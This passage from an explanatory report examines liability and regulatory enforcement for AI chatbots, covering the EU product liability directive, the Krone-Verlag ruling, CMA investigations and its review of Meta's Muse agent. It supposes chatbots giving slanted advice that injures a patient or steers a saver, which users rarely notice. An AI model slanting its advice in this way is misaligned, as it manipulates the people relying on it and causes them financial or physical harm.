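A patient injured after following a chatbot's slanted advice could try to claim compensation under the directive, including for earnings lost because of the injury. The developer would probably cite *Krone-Verlag* (2021). In that case, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The CJEU held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. The patient could answer that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, is software whose function is to produce the advice. No court has decided that question under the new directive.

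### Enforcement so far

UK enforcement has concentrated on prices, reviews and checkout pages. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers by October 2026. Since April, the CMA had settled seven, imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress. One investigation involves AI, but it concerns how Microsoft told subscribers about changes that included its Copilot assistant, not Copilot's output.

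Of these cases, the one most like the saver's is about choice architecture. Marks Electrical's *Conclusion of CMA Investigation* describes a settlement over how the retailer presented optional paid services at its online checkout. The retailer agreed to pay about £0.6 million to customers and a penalty of £0.7 million, reduced from £1.2 million because it settled. A web page is easier to investigate than a chatbot because every customer sees much the same page.

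The Italian cases against DeepSeek and two other AI companies ended with commitments about warnings and no finding that anyone had broken the law. The FTC's orders against DoNotPay and Workado concerned the companies' claims about their tools.

Regulators have begun to examine how AI agents behave in use. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) announced that Meta had already changed its terms to make them fairer. The CMA also said it would closely review how Muse is presented and how it works in practice, though it has not opened a formal case. It has asked users to report problems through an online form, but they are more likely to report wrong purchases and unexpected charges than slant, which they rarely notice.
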